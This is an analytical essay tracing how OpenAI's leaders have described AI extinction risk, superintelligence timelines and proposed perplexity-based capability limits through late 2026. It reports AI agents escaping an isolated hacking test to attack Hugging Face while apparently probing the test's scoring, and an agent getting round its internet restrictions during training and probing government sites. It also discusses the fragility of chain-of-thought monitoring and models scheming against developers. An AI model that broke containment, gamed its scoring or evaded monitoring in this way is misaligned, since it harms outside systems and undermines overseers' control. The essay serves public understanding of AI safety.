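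*Three Observations* does not mention extinction either, although Altman discussed other dangers in it at some length. He worried that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up", and that authoritarian governments might use AI for mass surveillance. In these cases people use AI against other people, whereas in 2015 he had described the danger of an indifferent machine that nobody controlled. He wrote that some decisions about AGI safety would probably be unpopular, but that in general he wanted to lean towards giving individuals more control over the technology.

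So the warnings did fade from Altman's essays. He may have become less worried, perhaps because current models were easier to direct than he had feared, or he may have decided that extinction did not belong in essays meant to make readers hopeful. The essays are not enough to tell which explanation is right. His and his colleagues' other statements from the same months are better evidence.

### What Altman said in interviews

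In July 2025 the comedian Theo Von asked Altman on his podcast whether AI development should slow down. According to Fortune (2025), Altman described a race between the leading companies and said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, somebody else would. He argued that control over AI might then pass to people who cared less about its effects on society. He had made the same argument to Musk in May 2015, and it assumes that a careless developer could do serious harm.

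He also admitted to Von how uncertain the future felt, but he took comfort from the past, in which people had always managed "to put ourselves at the center of the story". The past is a weak basis for that comfort, because people have been the most intelligent beings for all of recorded history. Their success at adapting to steam engines and computers is some reason to expect that they will find new work, but it is little evidence that they could keep control of something more intelligent than they are.

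In October Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people accidentally than about an AI deliberately taking over, according to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. This could happen if hundreds of millions of people talked to an AI every day and it nudged their opinions in one direction without anyone intending it. In June he had written that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm.

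The comparison with takeover is less informative than it seems, because a person can worry more about a likely moderate harm than about an unlikely fatal one and still think the fatal one probable enough to deserve a great deal of effort. The extinction that Altman feared in 2015, as a by-product of an AI pursuing some other aim, would arguably be an accident too.

Altman was less serene in these two interviews than in his essays, though neither interview shows that he had gone back to warning about extinction.

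### Two targets and an unsolved problem

On 28 October 2025 Altman and Pachocki presented OpenAI's plans in a livestream. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called the plans the company's first official timeline for AI research.

In the transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that deep learning might produce superintelligence in "less than a decade". That would be by October 2035, about 4,050 days after Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, so Pachocki's forecast is consistent with Altman's "a few thousand days". Pachocki explained that he meant systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes". That is an easier test than being far better than people in nearly every field, because a machine could pass it and still be worse than people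 at many other things.

He measured progress by how long a task would take a person. He said current models could handle tasks of about five hours, and he cited their results in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. He expected the length to keep growing rapidly, partly because models could be given far more time to think. He thought it would be reasonable to devote an entire data centre to a single important scientific problem.

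Pachocki then gave two dates that OpenAI was using for its internal planning:

1. By September 2026, it wanted AI "research interns" capable enough to speed up its own researchers meaningfully.
2. By March 2028, it wanted a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

(OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first, although Fortune (2026) reported that its agents had needed human help with more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed.)

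These are targets, which a company may set ambitiously to focus its staff, and both men hedged them heavily. Pachocki said OpenAI "may be quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called them plausible but said the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before". In a summary he posted afterwards, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", but said the public ought to know about it because the potential effects were so great.

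Pachocki spent much of his time on safety, which he divided into five layers. The outermost, systemic safety, consists of protections that work whatever the AI is like, such as limits on the data and devices it can reach. The next three are the AI's resistance to deliberate attacks, its reliability, and how well it follows the goals people give it. The innermost layer is value alignment, or what the AI "fundamentally cares about", and his questions about it included "Does it love humanity?"

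Pachocki thought value alignment was the most important long-term question for superintelligence, and said "It's definitely not solved yet". He reasoned that people can write fairly complete instructions for a task they understand, but not for one at or beyond the limit of human ability that a machine will work on for months. The machine will have to rely on its own principles for whatever the instructions leave out. This is close to Altman's explanation in 2015 of why a program with a badly chosen measure of success is dangerous.

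Pachocki was hopeful about one tool, the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. Researchers can read it to see what the model is doing. But if training rewards thoughts that look good, the model may learn to write them while doing something else. OpenAI therefore avoided rewarding or penalizing parts of the reasoning during training, so that they would remain an accurate record. It also showed ChatGPT's users only a summary. Pachocki argued that if the full text were part of the product, OpenAI would find it very hard to avoid tidying it up over time.

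The company had used the method widely in its own research, and he reported promising results, including from work with outside researchers on whether models scheme against their developers. He also said that it was "somewhat fragile" and not guaranteed to work. Even if it works, it only detects bad aims, so developers would still need another way to give models good ones.

Zaremba, the co-founder, also described a different worst case, in which somebody uses AI to create a pandemic. He wanted to build a network of organisations to deal with such dangers, and called this "AI resilience". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced it would spend $25 billion on AI resilience and on curing diseases.

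In one afternoon, OpenAI's leaders had said that superintelligence might be less than ten years away, that they hoped to automate AI research within 29 months, and that the most important safety problem remained unsolved. None of them mentioned extinction in their prepared remarks on research. But Sutskever and Leike had written in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, a risk that would remain if it arrived before the safety problem was solved.

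### "Potentially catastrophic"

Nine days later, on 6 November, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It added that developers should obviously not deploy such a system until they could reliably align and control it, which would take more technical work.

This is the best counterexample to the claim that the warnings faded, because OpenAI published it on the company website and it applies to OpenAI's own plans. Altman's blog posts were cheerful by late 2025, whereas in 2015 his blog was frightening and OpenAI's launch announcement was mild.

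The warning is weaker than its predecessors in two respects. "Catastrophic" is a broader term than the "human extinction" of July 2023. The rule also applies to deployment, which normally means letting customers or staff use a system, but a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe while its developers were still training or testing it. A rule against building one without adequate control would cover that case.

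OpenAI also raised the possibility that "the whole field should slow development" to study such systems more carefully as it got closer to recursive self-improvement. It called for research that would help the world decide whether to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. The week before, it had announced that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a machine could help build its own successor, so OpenAI was aiming to reach by that date very nearly the point at which it thought everyone might need to slow down.

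OpenAI's forecasts in the post were more restrained than those in the livestream. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but said it could be wrong. It thought current systems were more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. It also said it did "not know how to think about" systems that could do work that would take a person centuries.

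OpenAI was unsure what governments should do because it was unsure which of two futures to expect. If AI develops like earlier technologies, it argued, society will have time to adapt and ordinary policy should be enough, so almost all uses of today's models should face minimal extra regulation. If superintelligence instead arrives at a speed humanity has never experienced, OpenAI thought ordinary regulation probably could not do much, and companies would need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

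This has some merit, since a legislature that takes three years to pass a law cannot keep up with a technology that changes every three months. But OpenAI was more definite in May 2023, when it proposed an international authority with the power to inspect and restrict the most advanced projects. It named no such authority in the November post. If people cannot write rules fast enough once superintelligence is near, that seems a reason to write some beforehand.

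### Did Altman have something to sell?

The Digital Speaker's *The Intelligence Age*, a hostile commentary on the September 2024 essay, noted that Altman was "now raising billions in funding" and moving OpenAI away from its capped-profit model, which limited investors' returns. The commentary implies that he predicted superintelligence to attract money. That motive would also explain why he left out extinction, since sales pitches don't usually mention it.

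The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the essay was instead aimed at governments. He thought its real point was the appeal for infrastructure, because OpenAI could raise nearly all the money in the world and still fail if governments did not help with electricity. He called this a "self-serving call" ahead of a meeting of the UN General Assembly, although he preferred it to the European Union's approach. Altman did not say in the essay why he published it when he did, so both explanations are inferred from its timing.

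The essay's timing is weak evidence that Altman wrote it to impress investors, because OpenAI needed money so often. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that he wrote it for investors and that he simply wanted to say what he believed. If he wrote it for investors, it would almost certainly appear during a fundraising effort, say with a 95% chance. If he did not, it might still do so 70% of the time. On these invented figures, learning that the essay appeared during a fundraising effort should raise the probability that he wrote it for investors only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%.

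Altman's forecast could also be both his honest opinion and a pitch to investors, which makes the two hard to distinguish. He thought that progress depended on multiplying the resources behind each model, and a person who sincerely believes that will try to raise enormous sums and tell investors why.

The connection was plainer in October 2025, when OpenAI presented the forecast and the bill together. Altman said in the livestream that the company had committed itself to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, with a little over 30 gigawatts of capacity, and that it would need "much more than this" if the research went as Pachocki hoped. He wanted eventually to add a gigawatt every week at about $20 billion each, which comes to roughly $1 trillion a year. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, pointed out that OpenAI had completed its conversion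 into a public benefit corporation that same day, which gave it new ways to raise capital. (A public benefit corporation is a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control of it and about 26% of its shares.)

All this shows that Altman had a strong financial motive to make superintelligence sound near and pleasant, but not that he doubted what he wrote. If he had been adjusting his dates to suit investors, he could have offered something more exciting in 2024 than a range OpenAI had already given in 2023, and he would have had no need to tell his fans in January 2025 to calm down. His hedges are weaker evidence that he was sincere, because anyone seeking investment also has legal reasons to admit that a forecast may be wrong.

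The need for capital better explains the silence about extinction, but not fully. OpenAI needed capital at least as badly in November 2025 as in September 2024, yet it published a post in which it described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. Investors evidently did not prevent such a warning, so Altman could have included a similar one in any of his essays.

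## 2026: nearer dates, escaped agents and calls for limits

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that AI might set off a burst of discoveries in AI research as soon as 2027. Within days, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president asked every leading laboratory to accept limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people. Altman had emphasised a different danger for much of the year.

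### Power in too few hands

On 26 April Altman published OpenAI's operating principles. He expected AI to extend people's abilities far more than steam engines or electricity had, and imagined most people living more meaningful lives than most can today. He then wrote that "this outcome is not guaranteed" and warned that a small group might hold the power. In June Altman and Pachocki argued that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", because more of the world could then help build defences against AI's risks.

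Altman was still making this case on 23 August in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026), he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, meaning that society's choices should set its direction.

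Distributing AI widely is a sensible remedy if the danger is that some people will use it to dominate others, but as Slate Star Codex had objected in 2015, it does little about a machine that nobody can control. In June, Altman and Pachocki asked for systems that stay under human control, but they wrote mostly about who would benefit. By November, OpenAI had lost control of some much weaker systems, and Altman was asking whether people could control superintelligence at all.

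### The attack on Hugging Face

In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. AFP reported that nearly 700 agents took part (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, August 2026). METR, which examined the agents' behaviour, reported the same month that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

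The incident fits Altman's 2015 warning that programs pursue high scores in ways nobody predicts. It supports the rest of his argument much less, because OpenAI was able to stop these agents.

According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI had responded to the attack by pausing 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moving the engineers to securing its systems with the help of AI models.

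In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities. Critical is the highest rating in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous abilities. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the Preparedness team, which made those assessments. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) took the two events together as a sign that nobody was ready.

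The report about the team is better evidence that OpenAI changed who assesses its models than that it stopped assessing them. A company can close a team and give its work to other people, and somebody at OpenAI was still making assessments on 1 September, when the company rated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The timing does look bad, and OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team two years earlier.

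### A month of milestones and warnings

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after giving it that rating, and Brockman welcomed everyone to "the AGI era". That same month, the company announced that it had built its AI research intern, on the schedule it had set eleven months earlier. Meeting that target makes the next one, a fully automated researcher by March 2028, somewhat more believable. But outsiders can't easily judge the success, because OpenAI both set the target and decided that it had been met, and its agents had still needed a lot of human help.

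On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported a very different mood in the Axios article *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. According to its subheading, "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

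Altman had told Theo Von in July 2025 that OpenAI had to move quickly because somebody else would if it did not. Agreeing with Amodei was consistent with that argument, because a company that believes it will lose a race by slowing down alone has good reason to want its competitors to slow down too. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this agreement between the major laboratories rare on something so critical, but also pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration.

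OpenAI soon had to slow down on its own, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in training and testing its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) links the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) links it to incidents over the summer instead. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* adds that the agents had attacked several websites, including some belonging to the Australian government.

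Between the escape and the announcement, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

In November 2025, OpenAI suggested that the whole field might have to slow down one day. Ten months later it paused some of its own work without waiting for anyone else, which is much stronger evidence of caution than a public statement. The pause was temporary, and Punto Informatico notes that OpenAI announced even more powerful models in the months that followed. OpenAI had promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it judged for itself whether it had met that condition. The episode shows that OpenAI will accept a delay after an incident, but it is weaker evidence that the company would stop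 for as long as an unsolved problem required.

### One number for intelligence

Pachocki published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* the week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. In it, he suggested that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, as a more objective way to decide when to stop.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of one) in text it did not see in training, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

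Pachocki reported the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The third column below gives the perplexity itself, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
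| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

Perplexity scores barely change while the models' abilities change enormously. Pachocki explained that developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge body of text, then use other methods to bring out abilities it already has. Pretraining creates what he had earlier called "an alien mind", whose abilities are hard to foresee. He thought perplexity would remain useful because it tracks that stage. Ordinary tests become less useful over time, and most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2.

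He also thought the matter was urgent because research on pretraining might soon speed up as mathematics had. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when, after an upgrade to the model that scored about 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another. He found it "deeply surreal" to see answers to questions that he and his colleagues had thought about for a long time. In pretraining, he wrote, "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see" a rapid series of fundamental advances. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, described a loop in which clever ideas produce better models, which then come up with more clever ideas, in a comment reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Barak thought it unwise to race round this loop to models too capable for people to monitor, align and control.

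"Conceivably" is as weak as the "conceivable" in OpenAI's 2023 forecast, but the new date is far closer, at most about a year away. The date is for faster research, and superintelligence might follow soon afterwards, much later or not at all. Pachocki admitted that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which weakens his analogy between the two. Even if a model produced a hundred promising designs in an afternoon, training and comparing them would still take time. He answered that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. He also had some direct evidence, since AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's newest models, although he attributed most of the year's acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power.

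Pachocki's forecast about safety was gloomier. Sutskever and Leike had bet in 2023 that an automated researcher would help people align its more capable successors. Pachocki also expected AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining if developers let pretraining accelerate as much as it could. He wanted them to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI much better. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

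He also wanted developers to agree on how to challenge one another's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or release. He thought developers should do this by the time anyone first uses such a model, which can be well before customers see it.

### Would a limit on perplexity work?

A limit based on perplexity would catch some of the gains from better algorithms that a limit on computing power misses, because a better algorithm usually lowers a model's perplexity even on the same chips. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this point in a comment that thezvi reprinted. He was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural basis for limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, thanked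 the company for publishing the figures.

A limit on perplexity has its own loophole, because a model that reasons step by step before answering becomes far more capable without its perplexity improving, as Pachocki acknowledged. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were released nearly three years apart, and that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they would have blocked GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model, but allowed most of the reasoning models that made AI so much more useful and more dangerous. Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements for this reason, but the limit would then depend heavily on those other measurements.

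Comparing laboratories is harder still, because the score depends on how each company's software cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total error of 80. If one company's software cuts the file into 100 tokens, its model scores 80 / 100 = 0.80. If another company's software cuts it into 125 smaller tokens, its model scores 80 / 125 = 0.64, which would put it beyond the range where Pachocki expects new and unknown abilities.

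Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the error by the file's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on how the text is split. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* lists him among the doubters because he said that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, but he supported the initiative and joined it. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and method of splitting text, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a fair comparison between two companies is evidently possible. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case, with good reason, because the data is a private collection of OpenAI's own code.

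The choice of data matters even if everyone counts tokens the same way. A model trained mostly on software will predict OpenAI's code better than one trained on novels, regardless of which is more capable overall. Pachocki did not discuss the incentive a limit would create. Laboratories now work hard to lower perplexity, but under a limit they would benefit from a score that understated a model's capability. They could get one by keeping code similar to the test data out of the training set, so an inspector would need to see the training data as well as the score.

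According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers raised the simpler objection that a low perplexity score does not prove a model's answers are accurate. This is true, but it weakens the case for using perplexity to guide customers more than the case for basing safety limits on it, because a model can be wrong quite often and still be capable enough to be dangerous.

Nobody knows how low the score can go either. Some of the code is inherently unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 0.07 of the remaining 0.46, or about 15%. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, the same fall removes about 44% of the remaining 0.16. Pachocki warned that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger leaps in intelligence. A limit might therefore allow a larger leap than it appears to.

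Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for many years, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki had said much the same. This makes it difficult to choose a safe limit, because developers can learn what a model at 0.69 can do only by building one. They could stop well short of the range where they expect surprises, but they might then give up harmless models. thezvi also doubts that lower perplexity caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since nearly everything about AI models improves at the same time. If something else caused it, the next breakthrough could come at a score that everyone had considered safe.

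### Limits relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on 30 November. Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for common standards:

1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as developers grow more confident in their safety methods and as people become more capable.
2. Developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

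The first principle assumes that alignment is not enough for control. For example, a perfectly aligned system might give a government an economic plan that no economist can follow. The plan may be excellent, and ministers are free to reject it, but they have no basis for doing so except general unease. If it succeeds, they will probably approve the next one too. After a few years, they would still formally approve every plan but make almost none of the decisions themselves.

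The proposal goes further than OpenAI's earlier ones. The company's November 2025 condition applied only to deploying a superintelligence, whereas Altman and Brockman now wrote about building one. The yearly cap on capability that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would only have delayed superintelligence, but the new thresholds would prevent it altogether if nobody could meet the conditions attached to them.

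That would be a serious restriction if the proposal were complete. But as Constantin observed, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. A limit far above anything developers can build in the next five years would restrict nobody in that time. If each laboratory judges its own safeguards, the second principle requires little more than the Preparedness Framework already requires of OpenAI. Without a penalty, a laboratory that is falling behind its competitors can leave the agreement.

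Altman hoped to discuss perplexity under the White House Accord, in which the laboratories had agreed to establish safety standards, thezvi reports. The accord is voluntary and so carries no penalty, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Punto Informatico noted that Altman and Brockman did not mention law or government intervention, while Amodei called for legislation that day. OpenAI had itself asked for mandatory national rules in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, which makes the absence of such rules from the November text more surprising.

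The proposed measure also fits the first principle badly. Altman and Brockman wanted limits relative to people and thought perplexity, alongside other evaluations, was the most promising basis for them. But nobody can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.69 how much smarter than people a model is. Testing people on the same task would not help much, because a good programmer can understand and improve a colleague's code without being able to guess it token by token. Somebody would need another way to decide which scores correspond to "smarter than people" and "too much smarter".

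For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman avoided this problem by focusing on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start because researchers can already test it, for example by giving a model a forbidden task and seeing how often a monitor catches it. The test is likely to become harder to pass. According to Business Today, Brockman said in an interview that researchers now rely on reading the reasoning that models write out, and that more advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Pachocki had called the same method "somewhat fragile" a year earlier.

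Altman treated monitoring as the immediate constraint and expected a larger question to follow. In the post on X that NDTV Profit printed, he wrote that "soon society will have to decide how much smarter than people" AI should become. He did not say how society would decide or give a date.

### What "rather never" commits OpenAI to

In the best-known sentence of the November text, OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it. OpenAI thus ranks building superintelligence and keeping control first, never building it second, and building it and losing control last.

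But OpenAI will have to decide whether to continue without being certain of the outcome, when the chance of keeping control is 99%, or 90%, or impossible to estimate. Suppose someone values never building superintelligence at 0, building it and keeping control at 1, and building it and losing control at −L, where L is how bad the loss would be. If p is the chance of keeping control, the expected value of building is p − (1 − p) × L, which is greater than zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L).

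This person should build if the chance of keeping control is above 50% when L = 1, or above 99% when L = 99. People with either value of L could agree with OpenAI's sentence, because it implies only that L is greater than zero. The sentence does not specify how much risk OpenAI would accept, although interviewers had asked Altman in both July and September about the odds of extinction. A number would have to come from the second principle. If a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be, and that decision would reveal how bad they think losing control would be.

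The sentence still matters because Altman and OpenAI had earlier argued that stopping the technology would be very difficult or impossible, and the company has now said publicly that under some conditions it would prefer superintelligence never to exist. Employees, journalists and legislators can ask whether those conditions hold, and OpenAI will find it awkward to answer that the question is irrelevant because someone else would build it anyway.

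### Could OpenAI slow down by itself?

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought the proposal could have come from a satirical newspaper. Landymore wrote sarcastically, "If only there was someone who could do something about it," since Altman runs one of the biggest AI laboratories in the world.

OpenAI answered this in the text itself, saying that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards, and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Suppose that four laboratories are each due to cross a dangerous threshold next June. If only the most careful one pauses for six months, the other three still cross in June and the careful one falls behind. If all four pause, the crossing moves to December and none loses its place. A laboratory that believes this has a good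 reason to prefer a common rule.

But that is a poor reason to leave the rule vague. OpenAI could have promised not to go beyond a specific score until a particular advance in monitoring, provided that certain competitors promised the same. If they refused, OpenAI would have given up nothing. Its 2018 Charter contained a roughly similar promise, with a definite trigger and a condition about the other project.

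Anthropic took specific steps on its own hours before OpenAI published its proposal. According to Landymore, Amodei said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is very little time to discover that a model is dangerous, and thezvi noted that Anthropic had told investors its call for pacing did not describe its own timelines. Even so, outsiders can check whether Anthropic waited 14 days, while OpenAI has not yet proposed a number that they could check.

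OpenAI did disclose something that could hurt it when it published its perplexity figures. Altman called them "the most important thing" it had published in a while (also quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Laboratories usually guard such figures closely, and they help competitors see how far ahead or behind they are. It would be odd for OpenAI to give that information away if the proposal were only for show. The figures also advertise rapid progress, however, so publishing them could also benefit OpenAI. The disclosure is moderately good evidence of sincerity, and better evidence than the wording of the proposal.

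Punto Informatico asked whether this was yet another proposal that would never be carried out. By then, Microsoft had already responded to the perplexity figures by publishing a comparable score. thezvi wanted Anthropic and Google to do the same, but thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from replying before 14 December, when the quiet period after its IPO ended. Publishing scores is much easier than accepting a limit on them, so Microsoft's response does not yet show that any competitor would agree to stop.

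### Labradors and the handover of control

Altman and Brockman gave interviews in November in which Altman said that both of them strongly disagreed with the idea that people should gradually hand over control to AI, Business Today reported. He thought companies would have to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control, and allow for the pressure of competition. He said it would be "very bad" if the world and the companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

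He also said, "I don't want to be a Labrador." Business Today prints his next sentence as "I want my kids to be Labradors", which must be a mistake, because he went on to argue that people should keep the ability to decide, invent and shape their own future. Musk has long predicted that people will become like pet Labradors once superintelligence exists, according to an Axios report excerpted in *Being Against Handoverism*, a December commentary on thezvi.

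A Labrador has a comfortable life and nobody is trying to kill it, so the future Altman described is a permanent loss of control in which everyone may survive. That is an existential risk in the wider sense, but it is not extinction, which Altman and Brockman don't mention in the November text either. In 2015, Altman had written about machines that kill everyone. The two fears have the same cause, since an indifferent machine can kill people only if they can't stop it, and the limits he and Brockman proposed would help with both. But a reader who knew only the November statements would not learn that Altman had ever thought extinction possible.

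Altman's remarks were also part of a dispute with Anthropic. Axios had reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to give up free will to AI "absurd" and said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. thezvi thinks the criticism was uncharitable and came largely from OpenAI, and finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. The leaders of both companies say that people should stay in charge.

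They have not explained how people would do it. Barak suggested that AI systems could monitor other AI systems, and that well-aligned ones could stay ahead of badly aligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. He admitted that developers are not on course to achieve this. Achieving it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and according to thezvi, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, doubted that good intentions would be enough. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up hastening the machines' future "no matter what the original goal".

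thezvi concluded that the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover, and is no worse than one, is not to build superintelligence. Altman and Brockman have accepted that option as a last resort. In the same text they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

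## What OpenAI's leaders say when asked for a probability

Interviewers have asked Altman directly how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, but he came closest to giving a number when he hadn't been asked for one. In June 2023, a few weeks after he signed the extinction statement, a writer for The Atlantic asked him in Singapore what scenario he had in mind. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023) reports that he said people should take the chance of "existential calamity" seriously whether it was 0.5% or 50%. He said he had no exact number but was "closer to the 0.5 than the 50".

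This is a loose estimate, but it means at least one of OpenAI's leaders has put a figure on the danger. Read literally, a risk closer to 0.5% than to 50% could be anything up to about 25%. But people usually compare small risks by ratio, and by ratio the halfway point is 5%, which is ten times 0.5% and a tenth of 50%. Altman probably meant a few per cent at most.

Altman gave no date and did not say whether his answer assumed that somebody would build superintelligence. "Existential calamity" is also broader than extinction. He worried that an AI might hack into nuclear weapons systems, or that a misaligned model might create a pathogen that spreads fast, goes unnoticed for weeks and kills half its victims. At least half of humanity would survive that pathogen, so he presumably considered extinction less likely than an existential calamity.

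### "Very low"

On 30 July 2026, a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported that he called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range. He said anyone willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

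"Very low" is imprecise because what counts as low depends on what is at stake. A surgeon might call a 1% chance of death very low for a difficult heart operation, but an airline that ran 1,000 flights a day with a 1% chance of a crash on each would lose an average of ten planes a day. People could call either a 0.01% or a 2% chance that AI kills all eight billion people very low, but the expected number of deaths is 800,000 in the first case and 160 million in the second.

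TMZ also made the phrase less precise. It opened its article by reporting that, in Altman's view, AI "probably won't kill us all". That description would fit a 30% chance of extinction, which hardly anyone would call very low.

The reporter's question had no time limit either. An annual risk of 0.5% may sound very low, but if it stays constant, the total risk over 30 years is about 14% (1 − 0.995^30).

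Altman's answers do not form a trend, so they do not show that he has grown calmer. In 2015 he said AI would "probably most likely" end the world, but he was at least partly joking. In 2023 he put the odds closer to 0.5% than to 50%, but he was talking about a wider category than extinction. In 2026 he said the odds were "very low", which could be higher or lower than his 2023 answer.

### Ten, eight or six per cent

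Altman faced the question again six weeks later, when worry about AI was much higher. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 110 million views and that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

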